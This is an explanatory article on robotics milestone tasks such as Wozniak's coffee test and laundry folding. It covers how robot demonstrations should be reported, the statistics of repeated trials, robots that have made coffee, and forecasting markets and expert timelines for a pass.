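# Milestone Tasks as Markers of Robot Progress: The Coffee Test, Laundry Folding and the Case for a Time Horizon

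## What milestone tasks are and what a robot demonstration can show

A milestone task is a single everyday task that people take as a sign of general progress in robotics when a robot completes it. One well-known example is the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never been in. Another is folding a basket of mixed laundry. Companies build announcements around such tasks, and forecasters bet on when a robot will manage them. The tasks appeal to people partly because anyone can picture them and roughly judge whether the robot succeeded. But a video of a robot folding a shirt shows only that one robot folded one shirt once, and how much more a viewer can conclude depends on facts that the video rarely includes.

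A milestone task differs from both a benchmark and a product in use. In a benchmark, researchers run a fixed set of tasks many times each under written rules, so that they can compare scores across systems. A product in use is a robot that does useful work day after day for people who did not build it. A robot's success as a product may be little evidence of general ability. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that robot cleaners and lawn mowers are widespread despite their very narrow skills. Warehouse robots reliably pick thousands of kinds of item, but their owners can arrange the building around them, whereas a robot in a stranger's kitchen has to work with the kitchen as it is.

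### Why household chores

The choice of chores goes back to Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which refined seeing, grasping and walking over millions of years until they felt effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people still find it hard.

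The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives a second explanation in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). People cannot put their physical skills into words, so they cannot program them and do not write them down. No web forum explains how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. A language model trained on text from the web therefore learns a lot of mathematics but very little about how to do physical tasks. On this view, the paradox comes mostly from missing data, and it should weaken as companies record more physical work.

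The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it doesn't predict which will be easy or hard for machines. If he is right, how easily a person does a chore is a poor guide to when a robot will do it, and each chore needs its own evidence.

Chores involve disorder, which athletic feats lack. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Wai-keung Fung, writing in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), observes that a running track is predictable and its finish line does not move. A T-shirt changes shape as soon as the robot lifts one corner, and it may start inside out or tangled round a towel. Fung wrote that, as of October 2026, no robot could reliably handle the whole laundry process,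 from carrying the basket to ironing.

### How current robots are controlled

Most factory robots follow a script, such as welding the same joint in the same place thousands of times. Scripts fail in homes because objects such as towels land differently each time. Most recent household demonstrations instead use a robot foundation model, which developers train on broad data from many tasks and then use directly or fine-tune to control a robot. The model takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs a stream of motion commands. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, combines an open language model from Google with a much smaller component that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

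Training usually has two stages. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which the model learns general links between images, words and actions from very large and varied collections of data. Fine-tuning is further training of that general model on data for one task or setting. Physical Intelligence compares this to a person learning a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience. When the company attempted a set of difficult chores, it collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks, and its fine-tuned models succeeded about half the time. An ordinary vision-language model with no pre-training on robots did not succeed at any of the tasks after fine-tuning.

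Much of the fine-tuning data comes from teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large test of robot models on physical machines, used two common methods. Depending on the robot, the operator either uses a virtual-reality headset or moves a "leader" arm by hand, which the robot's own arm copies. The model then learns to reproduce what the person did. A person can also use the same equipment to control the robot throughout a demonstration, and viewers may not be able to tell. Rivière and Denain looked at footage of the home robot Neo watering plants and concluded that it did not appear to be autonomous.

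Some newer results did not need fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot folded laundry even though the model had no earlier data of that robot doing the task. The model also operated kitchen appliances without demonstrations of those tasks, but Physical Intelligence coached it in words. This is an advance, because talking a robot through a job takes far less work than recording a hundred examples, but the coaching is still human help that the phrase "no fine-tuning" leaves out.

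### Six facts that make a claim checkable

In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about robots specify the capability, the operating conditions, the costs and the human assistance. For a household task, this means reporting six facts: where the task starts and ends, its scope, what it took to adapt the robot, the human help, the number of attempts with the success rate, and the speed.

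A usable definition of a milestone task states in advance where the task starts and what counts as success, even if these seem obvious. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of their own team watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated, set the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two scored the run as a failure and one as a success. For basic laundry folding, Rivière and Denain exclude shirts that need unbuttoning and accept any fold that an average person would find satisfactory.

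The scope of a claim about a robot's ability is the range of objects, places and starting conditions the claim covers. For home robots, the important case is the unseen home, meaning one that contributed no data to the model's training before the test. Another attempt in the same kitchen with the same cups is not evidence of how the robot would do in other kitchens.

Adaptation is the extra data, training, setup or human help that a robot needs for each new place or object, and it can almost entirely determine whether the robot succeeds. In one part of their test, Nguyen and colleagues had evaluators invent tasks on the spot in homes, offices, food courts and other real places, and gave the models no training for those tasks. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. In another part, they collected 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of 20 fixed tasks, using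 the same robot and site as in the later test. The best model then averaged 82%, 84% and 94% on three types of robot arm. The tasks differed between the two parts, so adaptation does not explain the whole gap. On a humanoid robot, no model completed a single task even after the demonstrations.

An intervention is human help during an otherwise autonomous run, such as taking over the controls or straightening a shirt that has slipped. The robot's own retries are not interventions, but they also need reporting because, as Gao and colleagues note, a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt.

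The success rate is the share of attempts that the robot completes to a stated standard. Task progress is the average share of a task's steps completed across all attempts, including unfinished ones, and it is nearly always higher. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a model on flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but finished the whole task in only four. A video that stopped after the flip would have left out the failures in the other 19.

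A robot's speed is meaningful only relative to human time, the time a competent person takes to do the task. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and some of the footage they reviewed was sped up. Slowness may not matter much to an owner who is out at work, but it matters a great deal to anyone comparing two robots or using human time to measure difficulty, as the time horizon does. An AI system's time horizon is the human time of tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

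Take the sentence "the robot can fold a shirt". Both columns below are fair readings of it, and the figures are only illustrations.

| | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | Shirt flat on a table; ends when folded | Shirt crumpled in a basket, perhaps inside out; ends when folded and stacked |
| Scope | One shirt, one table, the same lighting | Any ordinary shirt, in an unseen home |
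| Adaptation cost | Hours of demonstrations with that shirt | None |
| Human help | A person lays out the shirt and fixes slips | None between basket and stack |
| Attempts and success rate | One filmed success out of an unknown number | 95 of 100 consecutive attempts |
| Speed | Ten times human time | Close to human time |

A company could truthfully announce the first and leave most of its audience believing the second. Forecasting sites try to prevent this confusion with resolution criteria, which are written conditions for settling a question as yes or no.

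### What a run of successes proves

Even if a company reports its attempts, ten successes in ten attempts are too few to show that the robot rarely fails.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher failure rate, *n* straight successes would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so this value is the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

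*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials, where doctors may be tempted to call a drug harmless because none of a handful of patients fell ill. The same formula applies to robots. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9%, so the robot could still ruin one shirt in four. The limit falls to 13.9% after twenty such runs and 5.8% after fifty. It takes about 300 to reach 1%.

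Even these limits favor the robot, because they assume that attempts are independent and conditions don't change. A shirt-folding model tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganized the lab, it failed all eight further runs, even though the shirts were put back in the same starting positions. More runs in the old layout would not have predicted this. For claims about new objects, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the number of objects matters rather than the number of runs, so 300 folds of the same three shirts are a sample of three.

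The uncertainty is just as wide when some trials fail. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark in simulation, reports that with 10 trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and that 100 trials narrow this to about 10. To tell a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, testers need roughly 356 independent trials of each. For robots that work for long stretches, testers can also report the mean time between failures, the average operating time from one failure to the next.

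### Why robotics has few shared benchmarks

The obvious remedy, giving every robot the same test, is harder to carry out than it is with language models. A tester can send the same thousand questions to any language model in an afternoon. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that robot tests on real hardware tend to be small, confined to laboratories and generally impossible to reproduce, and that very few are public.

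One reason is that the robots differ. A fixed arm can reach across a table without having to balance, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling. A model that does well on one robot can do badly on another. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked the same models on different robots, the rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Testing robots is also expensive. Somebody has to buy the robot, repair it, and put the cups back on the shelf after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that testing language models involves no such expense. *RoboColosseum* employed up to 30 full-time operators, and its tests ran for 41 days. Relying on volunteers has caused other problems. On RoboArena, an earlier shared test in which laboratories compared pairs of models, some teams signed up as evaluators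 but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

Nobody can reproduce a physical setting exactly, because sunlight moves across the table, cameras get nudged, and a towel never crumples the same way twice. A simulator can restore the same scene as often as the tester likes, but it is hard to simulate the fine contact between robots and objects that makes up most of folding a shirt.

Researchers have started to work around the problem of copying scenes exactly. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) lets each laboratory draw its own arrangements at random from a shared set, and its statistics allow for some arrangements being harder than others. A trial in two laboratories showed that different robots can be compared this way. However, detecting a difference takes many runs, and the method still relies on each laboratory scoring itself honestly.

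## The coffee test and the robots that have made coffee

The coffee test requires a robot to enter a house it has never been in and make a cup of coffee with what it finds there. Robots already make coffee in laboratories and cafés, and since 2025 a few have done difficult parts of the test well. No developer appears to have claimed a pass as of early December 2026. How close anyone has come depends on the version of the test, because the wording has changed a good deal since Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the remark that inspired it.

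### From a prediction to a test

Wozniak had made the remark by July 2007, though some accounts date it to 2010. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post of 23 July, quotes an interview he gave to the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now. Asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, he said it was, but very slowly. He thought each robot would do one thing well, "but we never will see a robot that makes a cup ...". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the remark to a PC World interview of 19 July 2007. IDG published both magazines, so this was probably the same interview.

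Wozniak's reason was that a person making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of life, and a computer would have to go through the same learning process. It would have to get to the house, open the door properly, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and spot what might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program this and that a machine would have to learn by watching people make coffee. The writer at Charcoal Design objected that programmers can do the learning on the machine's behalf, as they did for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nearly twenty years later, Wozniak looks right about the method, since the robots that pull espresso today learned from recordings of people. His claim that a robot would never make coffee in a stranger's house looks much less safe.

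The remark became a test in October 2009, at a workshop at the University of Tennessee. Ben Goertzel, Itamar Arel and other researchers met there to plan a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad range of abilities that people have. J. Storrs Hall proposed the test, under the name "the Wozniak Test", though Goertzel often gets the credit. Hall's account is in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*.

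Hall's robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It rings or knocks, explains itself to the householder and goes in when invited. Then it finds the kitchen, supplies and equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and for some steps it must, but nobody may help it physically. Hall guessed that a 10-year-old with a week of practice in various homes could do this in the vast majority of houses.

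*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall co-authored, contains almost the same text, with two small but important changes. Hall had called the task a *pons asinorum*, an early hurdle that stops people who are not ready to go further. The 2012 article treats it as equivalent to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The article also requires the robot to find "local" supplies and equipment, which rules out building a coffeemaker into the robot, a shortcut Hall had mentioned. It adds that the robot should cope if it knocks on the wrong door or nobody is home, avoid bumping into pets, and know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not.

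Most people know a much shorter version, without the householder, the questions or the serving. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, called it the Wozniak "coffee test" and reduced it to one sentence: go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, learning what the buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. MIRI repeated this sentence as one possible working definition of AGI. By 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* had a slightly different list of steps, in which the robot finds the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, adds water and pushes the proper buttons.

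Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the test as "often attributed" to Wozniak. The caution is deserved, because in 2007 he was making a prediction rather than defining intelligence. In 2015, according to Assembly's *What Does the Woz Want*, he turned the prediction into a challenge, daring some entrepreneur to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. He also told Computerworld that if he were young today, he would go into robotics and design that robot himself.

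### What the wording leaves open

In the popular version of the coffee test, a robot must, without help, enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, locate the machine, coffee, water and a mug, work out how to use the machine, and brew a cup. Each requirement can be interpreted in an easier or harder way.

An "unfamiliar" house could mean one absent from the robot's training data or one that nobody on the team has entered. If an engineer scans the rooms the day before and loads a map, the house could meet the first definition but not the second. The test also doesn't specify a number of houses. At 95% confidence, one success in one house is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, quotes a stricter version that requires making coffee in three unfamiliar places without any mistakes, but three successes would only lower that limit to 63%.

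The more the robot may ask, the easier it is to find things. If the householder tells it that the mugs are in the second cupboard, the water goes in at the back and the left button needs two presses, the householder has done most of the figuring out. Hall bans only physical help, so his rules would allow this and the kind of spoken coaching that Physical Intelligence gave π0.7 when the model operated kitchen appliances.

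The type of machine probably makes the biggest difference. With a pod machine, the robot drops in a capsule, closes a lid and presses a button. A filter machine needs a paper filter, a measured amount of ground coffee and water in the right tank. For espresso, the robot has to pack the grounds into a portafilter, a metal basket with a handle, and twist it into the machine with some force. Instant coffee fails the popular version of the test, read literally, because there is no coffee machine to identify, but a kettle could count as equipment under Hall's rules. Hall also accepted that a robot might carry a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured. Models trained on the web have probably learned many of the manuals, so a robot using one may now be able to work out the buttons partly from memory.

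The short wording of the test doesn't define a successful brew, so a robot that took three hours and spilled water all over the counter would pass. A robot that failed in nine houses and succeeded in the tenth would also pass if its developers published only the tenth result.

Benchmark designers avoid these problems by testing a small piece of the job. In one *RobotAgentBench* (2026) task, the coffee machine and cup are ready before the robot starts. The robot must find a button, press it, and press it again once there is enough coffee, while the lighting changes or flashes. This is a reasonable test of whether a robot's vision can cope with bad light. But if a robot succeeded, it would be accurate to report that it "operated a coffee machine", and readers would imagine it had done far more than press a button twice.

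### Robots that have made coffee

The robot that has come closest to searching a kitchen is an arm with seven movable joints, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025). Ruaridh Mon-Williams led the work, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2025. The arm takes a spoken or written instruction, examines its surroundings and looks for a mug, sometimes working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio, and can carry on if someone bumps or moves the mug.

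Opening an unknown drawer is close to the spirit of the test, since the robot has to discover how something works. Making the coffee was easier because the robot had no coffee machine to figure out. The coffee was instant, according to a separate notice from the University of Edinburgh (2025). The arm also started in the kitchen, and the university's photograph shows it pouring water into a cup that a person is holding.

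That same month, the humanoid robot in *Being-0* (2025) did a different part of the job in its own laboratory. It carried a cup to a coffee machine and set it in the holder, and its planning software then moved on to choosing a drink from the machine's display.

In November 2025, the company Sunday showed its home robot, Memo, doing the fiddly part of making espresso. According to Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025), Memo picked up the portafilter, pressed the coffee down while holding it in mid-air, locked the portafilter into an ordinary consumer machine and pushed the button. Pressing the coffee takes two hands and millimetre precision, and locking the portafilter takes a lot of torque, so few robots could do both. Sunday trained its model, ACT-1, for this task and did not say how many attempts Memo made. The demonstration also started with the portafilter within reach and ended when Memo pushed the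 button.

The same announcement also covers another part of the coffee test, getting around an unfamiliar home. Memo cleared a dining table and loaded the dishwasher in several Airbnb homes that had contributed no training data. It navigated using a 3D map of each home, which Sunday supplied. The same model had also operated an espresso machine, but Sunday did not report it doing both in one run.

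The longest coffee run comes from Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π*0.6* that their robot made espresso drinks on a professional machine for 13 hours straight. A post by the company gives the hours as 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours, so either the day included breaks or the figures describe different runs.

The robot reached this level through practice. The developers took a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of espresso-making. They then let the robot attempt the task repeatedly. People labeled each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. A second model learned from these attempts to predict how far the robot was from finishing. Actions that left the robot closer to success than this model had predicted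 were labeled good, and the rest bad. The main model was trained on both kinds with their labels, so that the developers could prompt it to produce only good actions.

Amin and colleagues found that on some of their hardest tasks this more than doubled the amount of work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. Halving could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, and only the second would suit a café. The 13-hour run gives a better sense of reliability. If a drink took, say, five minutes, the robot would make 156 drinks in that time. Making them all without a failure would put the failure rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. However, "13 hours straight" means only that the robot kept going, and some drinks may have gone wrong. Even a run without failures would be evidence only about that machine in that room.

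It is also unclear how much of each drink the robot made. The software vendor MindStudio describes a latte task, also with a 13-hour run. If its account is accurate, a person steamed the milk, while the robot handled the espresso, poured the milk and carried the full cup to a coaster.

Café robots are far faster. In August 2026, a robot barista in a Beijing shopping centre made 202 cups in an hour, a Guinness World Record, according to SB News' *Robot barista in Beijing breaks world record*. Each drink takes 20 to 30 seconds, and the production line works on seven or eight orders at once. In *两分钟做一杯咖啡，服务机器人正走进更多生活场景*, Chen (2026) reports seeing another machine in Beijing that makes an Americano or a latte in two minutes and copies a customer's uploaded picture onto the foam.

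These robots do not count towards the coffee test. Their builders choose the coffee machine and decide where the beans, water and cups go, so the robot doesn't have to find anything or work anything out. A humanoid shape makes no difference. *Kavárnu v Pekingu řídí humanoidní robot, pokořil i rekord* (Kurfürst, 2026) describes the record-holder as a humanoid that runs the whole café alone, but the robot would probably be useless in a stranger's kitchen. Hall's remark about building a coffeemaker into the robot applies almost exactly, though here the builders have made the robot part of the coffee-making equipment.

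The table scores four of these robots on what their developers or reporters described.

| Clause | Edinburgh arm | Sunday's Memo with ACT-1 | Physical Intelligence's espresso robot | Beijing café robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an unfamiliar house | No | Not for coffee; cleared tables in unseen homes | Not for coffee; folded laundry in a new home | No |
| Find the kitchen | No | Not for coffee; used a supplied 3D map | No | No |
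| Find machine, coffee, water and mug | Mug only, by searching drawers | Not shown | Not shown | No, all in fixed places |
| Work out the machine | No machine, but worked out unfamiliar drawers | No, trained on the task | No, trained on the task | No, part of the installation |
| Brew | Yes, instant coffee | Shown up to the button press | Yes, for 13 hours | Yes, 202 cups in an hour |
| No physical help | Unclear; a person holds the cup in a photograph | Unclear | Unclear; a person may have steamed the milk | Yes, the café has no staff |

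A robot has to get through all the clauses in one visit, so combining the best cell in each row overstates how close the test is to being done. If a robot managed each of the six clauses 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would complete the test in only 53% of houses. In practice the failures may not be independent, since a cluttered kitchen makes several steps harder at once.

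The weakest row is working out how to use the machine, because a robot trained on the task doesn't need to work it out. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is the best evidence of progress here. Its success at untrained tasks surprised the company's researchers, according to OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*. A robot that can operate one unfamiliar appliance has some chance with an unfamiliar coffee machine, but it would have to manage without the coaching π0.7 received, unless the test's rules allowed it.

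In the most recent kitchen demonstration, a video from Tau Robotics founder Alexander Koch shows one of the company's humanoids making him a burger from start to finish and then cleaning up. Edwards (2026) reported on the video on 5 December 2026 in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*. The video is a single continuous take, so it can't combine the best moments of several attempts, and it plays at up to four times normal speed. Making a burger is arguably harder than making coffee with a pod machine. But the video shows only one meal, and the claim was that the robot made it in one take, not that it could find ingredients in a stranger's house.

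### Whether a pass would show general intelligence

Adams and colleagues thought a pass would be very significant. In most robotics research, somebody defines the task and sets up the scene, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the problems before it can solve them. They also thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because programming the movements for every combination of machine, counter and coffee tin would be too expensive. Developers would instead have to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

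This argument has weakened because fine-tuning has made it fairly easy to teach a robot one chore, at least to a middling success rate. A company that wanted the publicity of being first to pass could record people making coffee in several hundred kitchens and train a robot on the recordings, without teaching it to wash up as well. Testers could easily check for this by asking the robot to make toast after it makes the coffee.

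Although Goertzel co-authored the 2012 article, he had doubts of his own. He and Wigmore observed that for any practical test of this kind, some researchers believe it captures the core of general intelligence while others expect a narrow system to pass it. They explained this with a hypothetical case in which general intelligence needs ten components that only work well together. A system with six of them would perform badly at almost everything, and for any particular task, engineers could build something simpler that does it better. The first robot to pass the coffee test would then probably be a specialized one, and a team more than halfway to general intelligence might have nothing impressive to show. Goertzel and Wigmore presented this as a conjecture. It is convenient for researchers with few results, and they seemed to be aware of that, since they wrote that they would love to have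 a good test.

In the discussion under their post, Richard Loosemore said he would only be interested in a robot that could show a history of learning skills up to and including coffee-making. Goertzel replied that developers could fake this by programming in the final ability and revealing it gradually. Russell Wallace made the simpler point that general intelligence is about many tasks, so one test can't measure it, but a large collection of tests might. I think Wallace's point is harder to answer than Loosemore's.

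 No rewording of the coffee test would meet it.

History also gives some reason for caution. MIRI recalls that in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a chess program of grandmaster strength to bring machines very close to ultra-intelligence. The programs that later beat the best human players could do nothing else. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken one as a sign of AGI, but Google got its cars to drive partly by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand. Sunday's 3D maps of homes are a similar shortcut. They are sensible engineering, but they remove some of the difficulty that made the task look like a test of intelligence.

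The main difficulty of the test has also changed since 2009. Hall listed speech recognition, language understanding, planning, vision and manipulation among the abilities robots lacked. Language models now supply much of the conversation and planning without needing a body. A robot that passed today would mostly demonstrate new physical abilities: handling unfamiliar objects, recovering from slips, and doing so reliably in one house after another. A pass under Hall's rules in several dozen homes would therefore be strong evidence of general household manipulation, but it would add much less to what people know about machine intelligence. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since a system may reason well but handle objects badly.

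People who want a test of general intelligence have mostly proposed something larger. Adams and colleagues themselves treat coffee-making as a special case of AI researcher Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines would have to be able to do most of the jobs people are paid to do. MIRI preferred Nilsson's test to the coffee test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests the whole job of caring for an elderly person at home. The robot would have to adapt to that person, their family and friends and the details of the house, and keep adapting as the person ages. Such a test would take years to run, and people probably still use the coffee test in large part because it takes only an afternoon.

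## Forecasting questions about coffee, cooking and laundry

A bet on the coffee test has to be settled on a fixed date, so bettors need to know what would count as a pass. The short popular wording is too vague for this, so forecasters have written longer versions, along with similar questions about cooking and folding laundry, and put probabilities on them. Two of the resulting forecasts look contradictory because they are about different events. In May 2026, traders on one site gave robots a 73% chance of passing before 2029, while the median date from a panel of experts was 2034.

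### The coffee test as a bet

Manifold is a site where people bet on questions that other users write. They bet with play money, called mana (Ṁ), and the price of a question works as a probability. The person who writes a question normally settles it too. Manifold's market on whether a robot will pass the coffee test before 2029 has these resolution criteria:

- The robot enters an unfamiliar home, finds the kitchen and gets around autonomously, avoiding obstacles and coping with different lighting and floors.
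- It recognizes and handles equipment and ingredients, such as coffee makers, filters, grinders, kettles, beans and water.
- It follows a logical order of steps and adjusts to the equipment available.
- It produces a properly prepared cup of coffee within 20 minutes.
- Somebody publishes a report on the robot's design, capabilities and performance, including the time it took, and a peer-reviewed journal or a relevant media outlet covers the result.

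The time limit is the biggest improvement on the popular version of the coffee test, which a robot could pass even if it took three hours. Suppose a person needs five minutes to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A robot that took three to ten times as long, the range Rivière and Denain estimate, would need 15 to 50 minutes, so many robots that could make the coffee would still fail by exceeding the time limit.

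Like the popular version, the criteria don't specify how many homes the robot must work in or how often it must succeed, so one cup in one home could be enough. They also don't define "unfamiliar". The word "autonomously" appears only in the condition about getting around the home, so somebody holding Yes shares could argue that a person may take over the arm while the robot is handling the mug.

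The criteria are also vague about equipment. They give the grinder and filters only as examples, after "such as", so whoever settles the question could accept a pod machine or insist on something harder. Adjusting to variations in equipment seems to require more than one kitchen, since a robot can't show this by using one machine once, but no condition mentions a second kitchen. A trader on a sister market, where Manifold users bet on the year of the first pass, wanted a much harder test in which the robot would recognize an Aeropress or a French press, find the grinder, and ask which method the householder prefers. The trader also hoped for tests in several homes.

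### What the prices are worth

The "before 2029" market rose from 56% on 2 November 2025, when Manifold showed 18 traders, to 73% on 9 May 2026. This change is larger than it looks, because the price should fall as the deadline approaches if no robot passes the test. With 38 months left, a 56% chance works out at about 23% a year, assuming the same chance every year. No robot passed the test during the winter, so at that rate the price would have fallen to about 50% by May. The actual price of 73%, with less than 32 months left, implies about 39% a year.

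However, it took little trading to move the price, and all of it was in play money. Between the two dates, the number of traders rose from 18 to 22, and total trading rose from Ṁ1,377 to about Ṁ1,800. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000, so all the trading in the market's history came to less than two people's starting balances. Some of the traders' evidence was also weak. One linked to a video of a home robot's launch and wrote that a pass seemed likely in 2026, but later reported that the company was still gathering training data in its first customers' homes. Another comment cited SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays in virtual 3D worlds, as good news for robot navigation.

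Manifold users have also opened markets with other deadlines, and the prices are not very consistent. The market for a pass before 2030 stood at 80% in April 2025, 24 points above the "before 2029" price seven months later. A trader asked in the comments why there was such a big jump for one extra year. The market with a 2035 deadline was at 92% in January 2025, when it had eight traders.

The sister market divides the probability among periods. In July 2025, Manifold showed 38% for 2025 to 2027, 33% for 2028 to 2030, and the rest spread thinly up to 2050. The first two periods give a 71% chance of a pass before 2031, which is less than the 80% that other traders had given for a pass before 2030 three months earlier. The market's headline date, 6 July 2030, is an average that a few bets on the 2040s pull later. A pass becomes more likely than not around the start of 2029. All these markets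 seem to share the same criteria, so the differences probably arise from a handful of people betting at different times.

### A human takes the coffee test

Another user wrote a parody on Manifold that copies the criteria almost word for word but asks whether a human, rather than a robot, will pass before 2040. The market opens with apologies to Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who wrote the robot version. It resolves Yes only if someone publishes a report on the human's design, capabilities and performance, and a journal or media outlet covers the findings.

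In April 2025, traders on Manifold gave a robot a 91% chance of passing the coffee test by 2040 and a human a 73% chance. By July the human's chance had risen to 76%. Millions of people could already pass, so the lower figure for humans reflected doubt about whether anyone would write up an attempt, whether a news outlet would cover it, and what the question's author, who reserved the right to use discretion, would accept.

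The serious markets, like the joke one, require both an ability and documentation of it. The missing 24 points don't measure the risk that a robot passes without proper documentation, because a company with a successful robot has every reason to publish, whereas nobody publishes reports about people making coffee. Some of the bets were probably jokes too. The documentation requirement can also make a Yes too easy. If a technology site repeats a company's description of its own video, the media condition is met even though no outsider has checked anything. The criteria require credible documentation, but whoever settles the market will often have only the company's account to go on.

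### Where the date of 2034 comes from

Gunz, who quotes the version of the test with three unfamiliar places, gives 2034 as the experts' median without naming a survey. Imnovation Hub's *The Dawn of Intelligent Robotics and the Shift in How We Work* attributes the date to "Wave 7: Robotics and Physical AI", a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Its report on the following wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), confirms that a recent wave covered robotics. Imnovation Hub's claim that robots will pass reliably from 2034 onwards is too strong, because about half of the experts expect a date later than the median.

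The experts' test is much harder than Manifold's, since the robot has to make coffee in three different places, each as complex as an ordinary home, without any mistakes. If a robot succeeds in 20% of unfamiliar homes and its developers try five, they have a 67% chance of filming at least one success, which might be enough for Manifold. The same robot has a 0.8% chance of succeeding in three homes in a row. It would have to succeed in about 79% of homes to have an even chance at all three. Getting from 20% to 79% could easily take several years, so a high chance of a Manifold pass before 2029 is compatible with a median of 2034 for the experts' test.

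Requiring success in three homes is a strict test only if someone counts all the attempts. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three. If its developers try ten sets of three homes without disclosing it, they have a 74% chance of at least one perfect set.

The panel's dates may be too late. In the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon on software tasks, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. But this was about software, so the panel's dates for kitchen tasks could still be right.

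The panel has also considered a less demanding version of the coffee task. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an effective altruism forum post, quotes what appears to be the panel's slow-progress scenario. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. An expert could therefore expect coffee-making robots even if progress is slow, and still not expect a robot to pass the three-home test until well into the 2030s.

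### From a cup of coffee to a competent cook

A harder kitchen milestone came out of a public argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then, but Musk did not accept. Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and Musk would have won if AI managed at least three. Four were about films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs. The other was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which Marcus described as an extension of Wozniak's cup of coffee.

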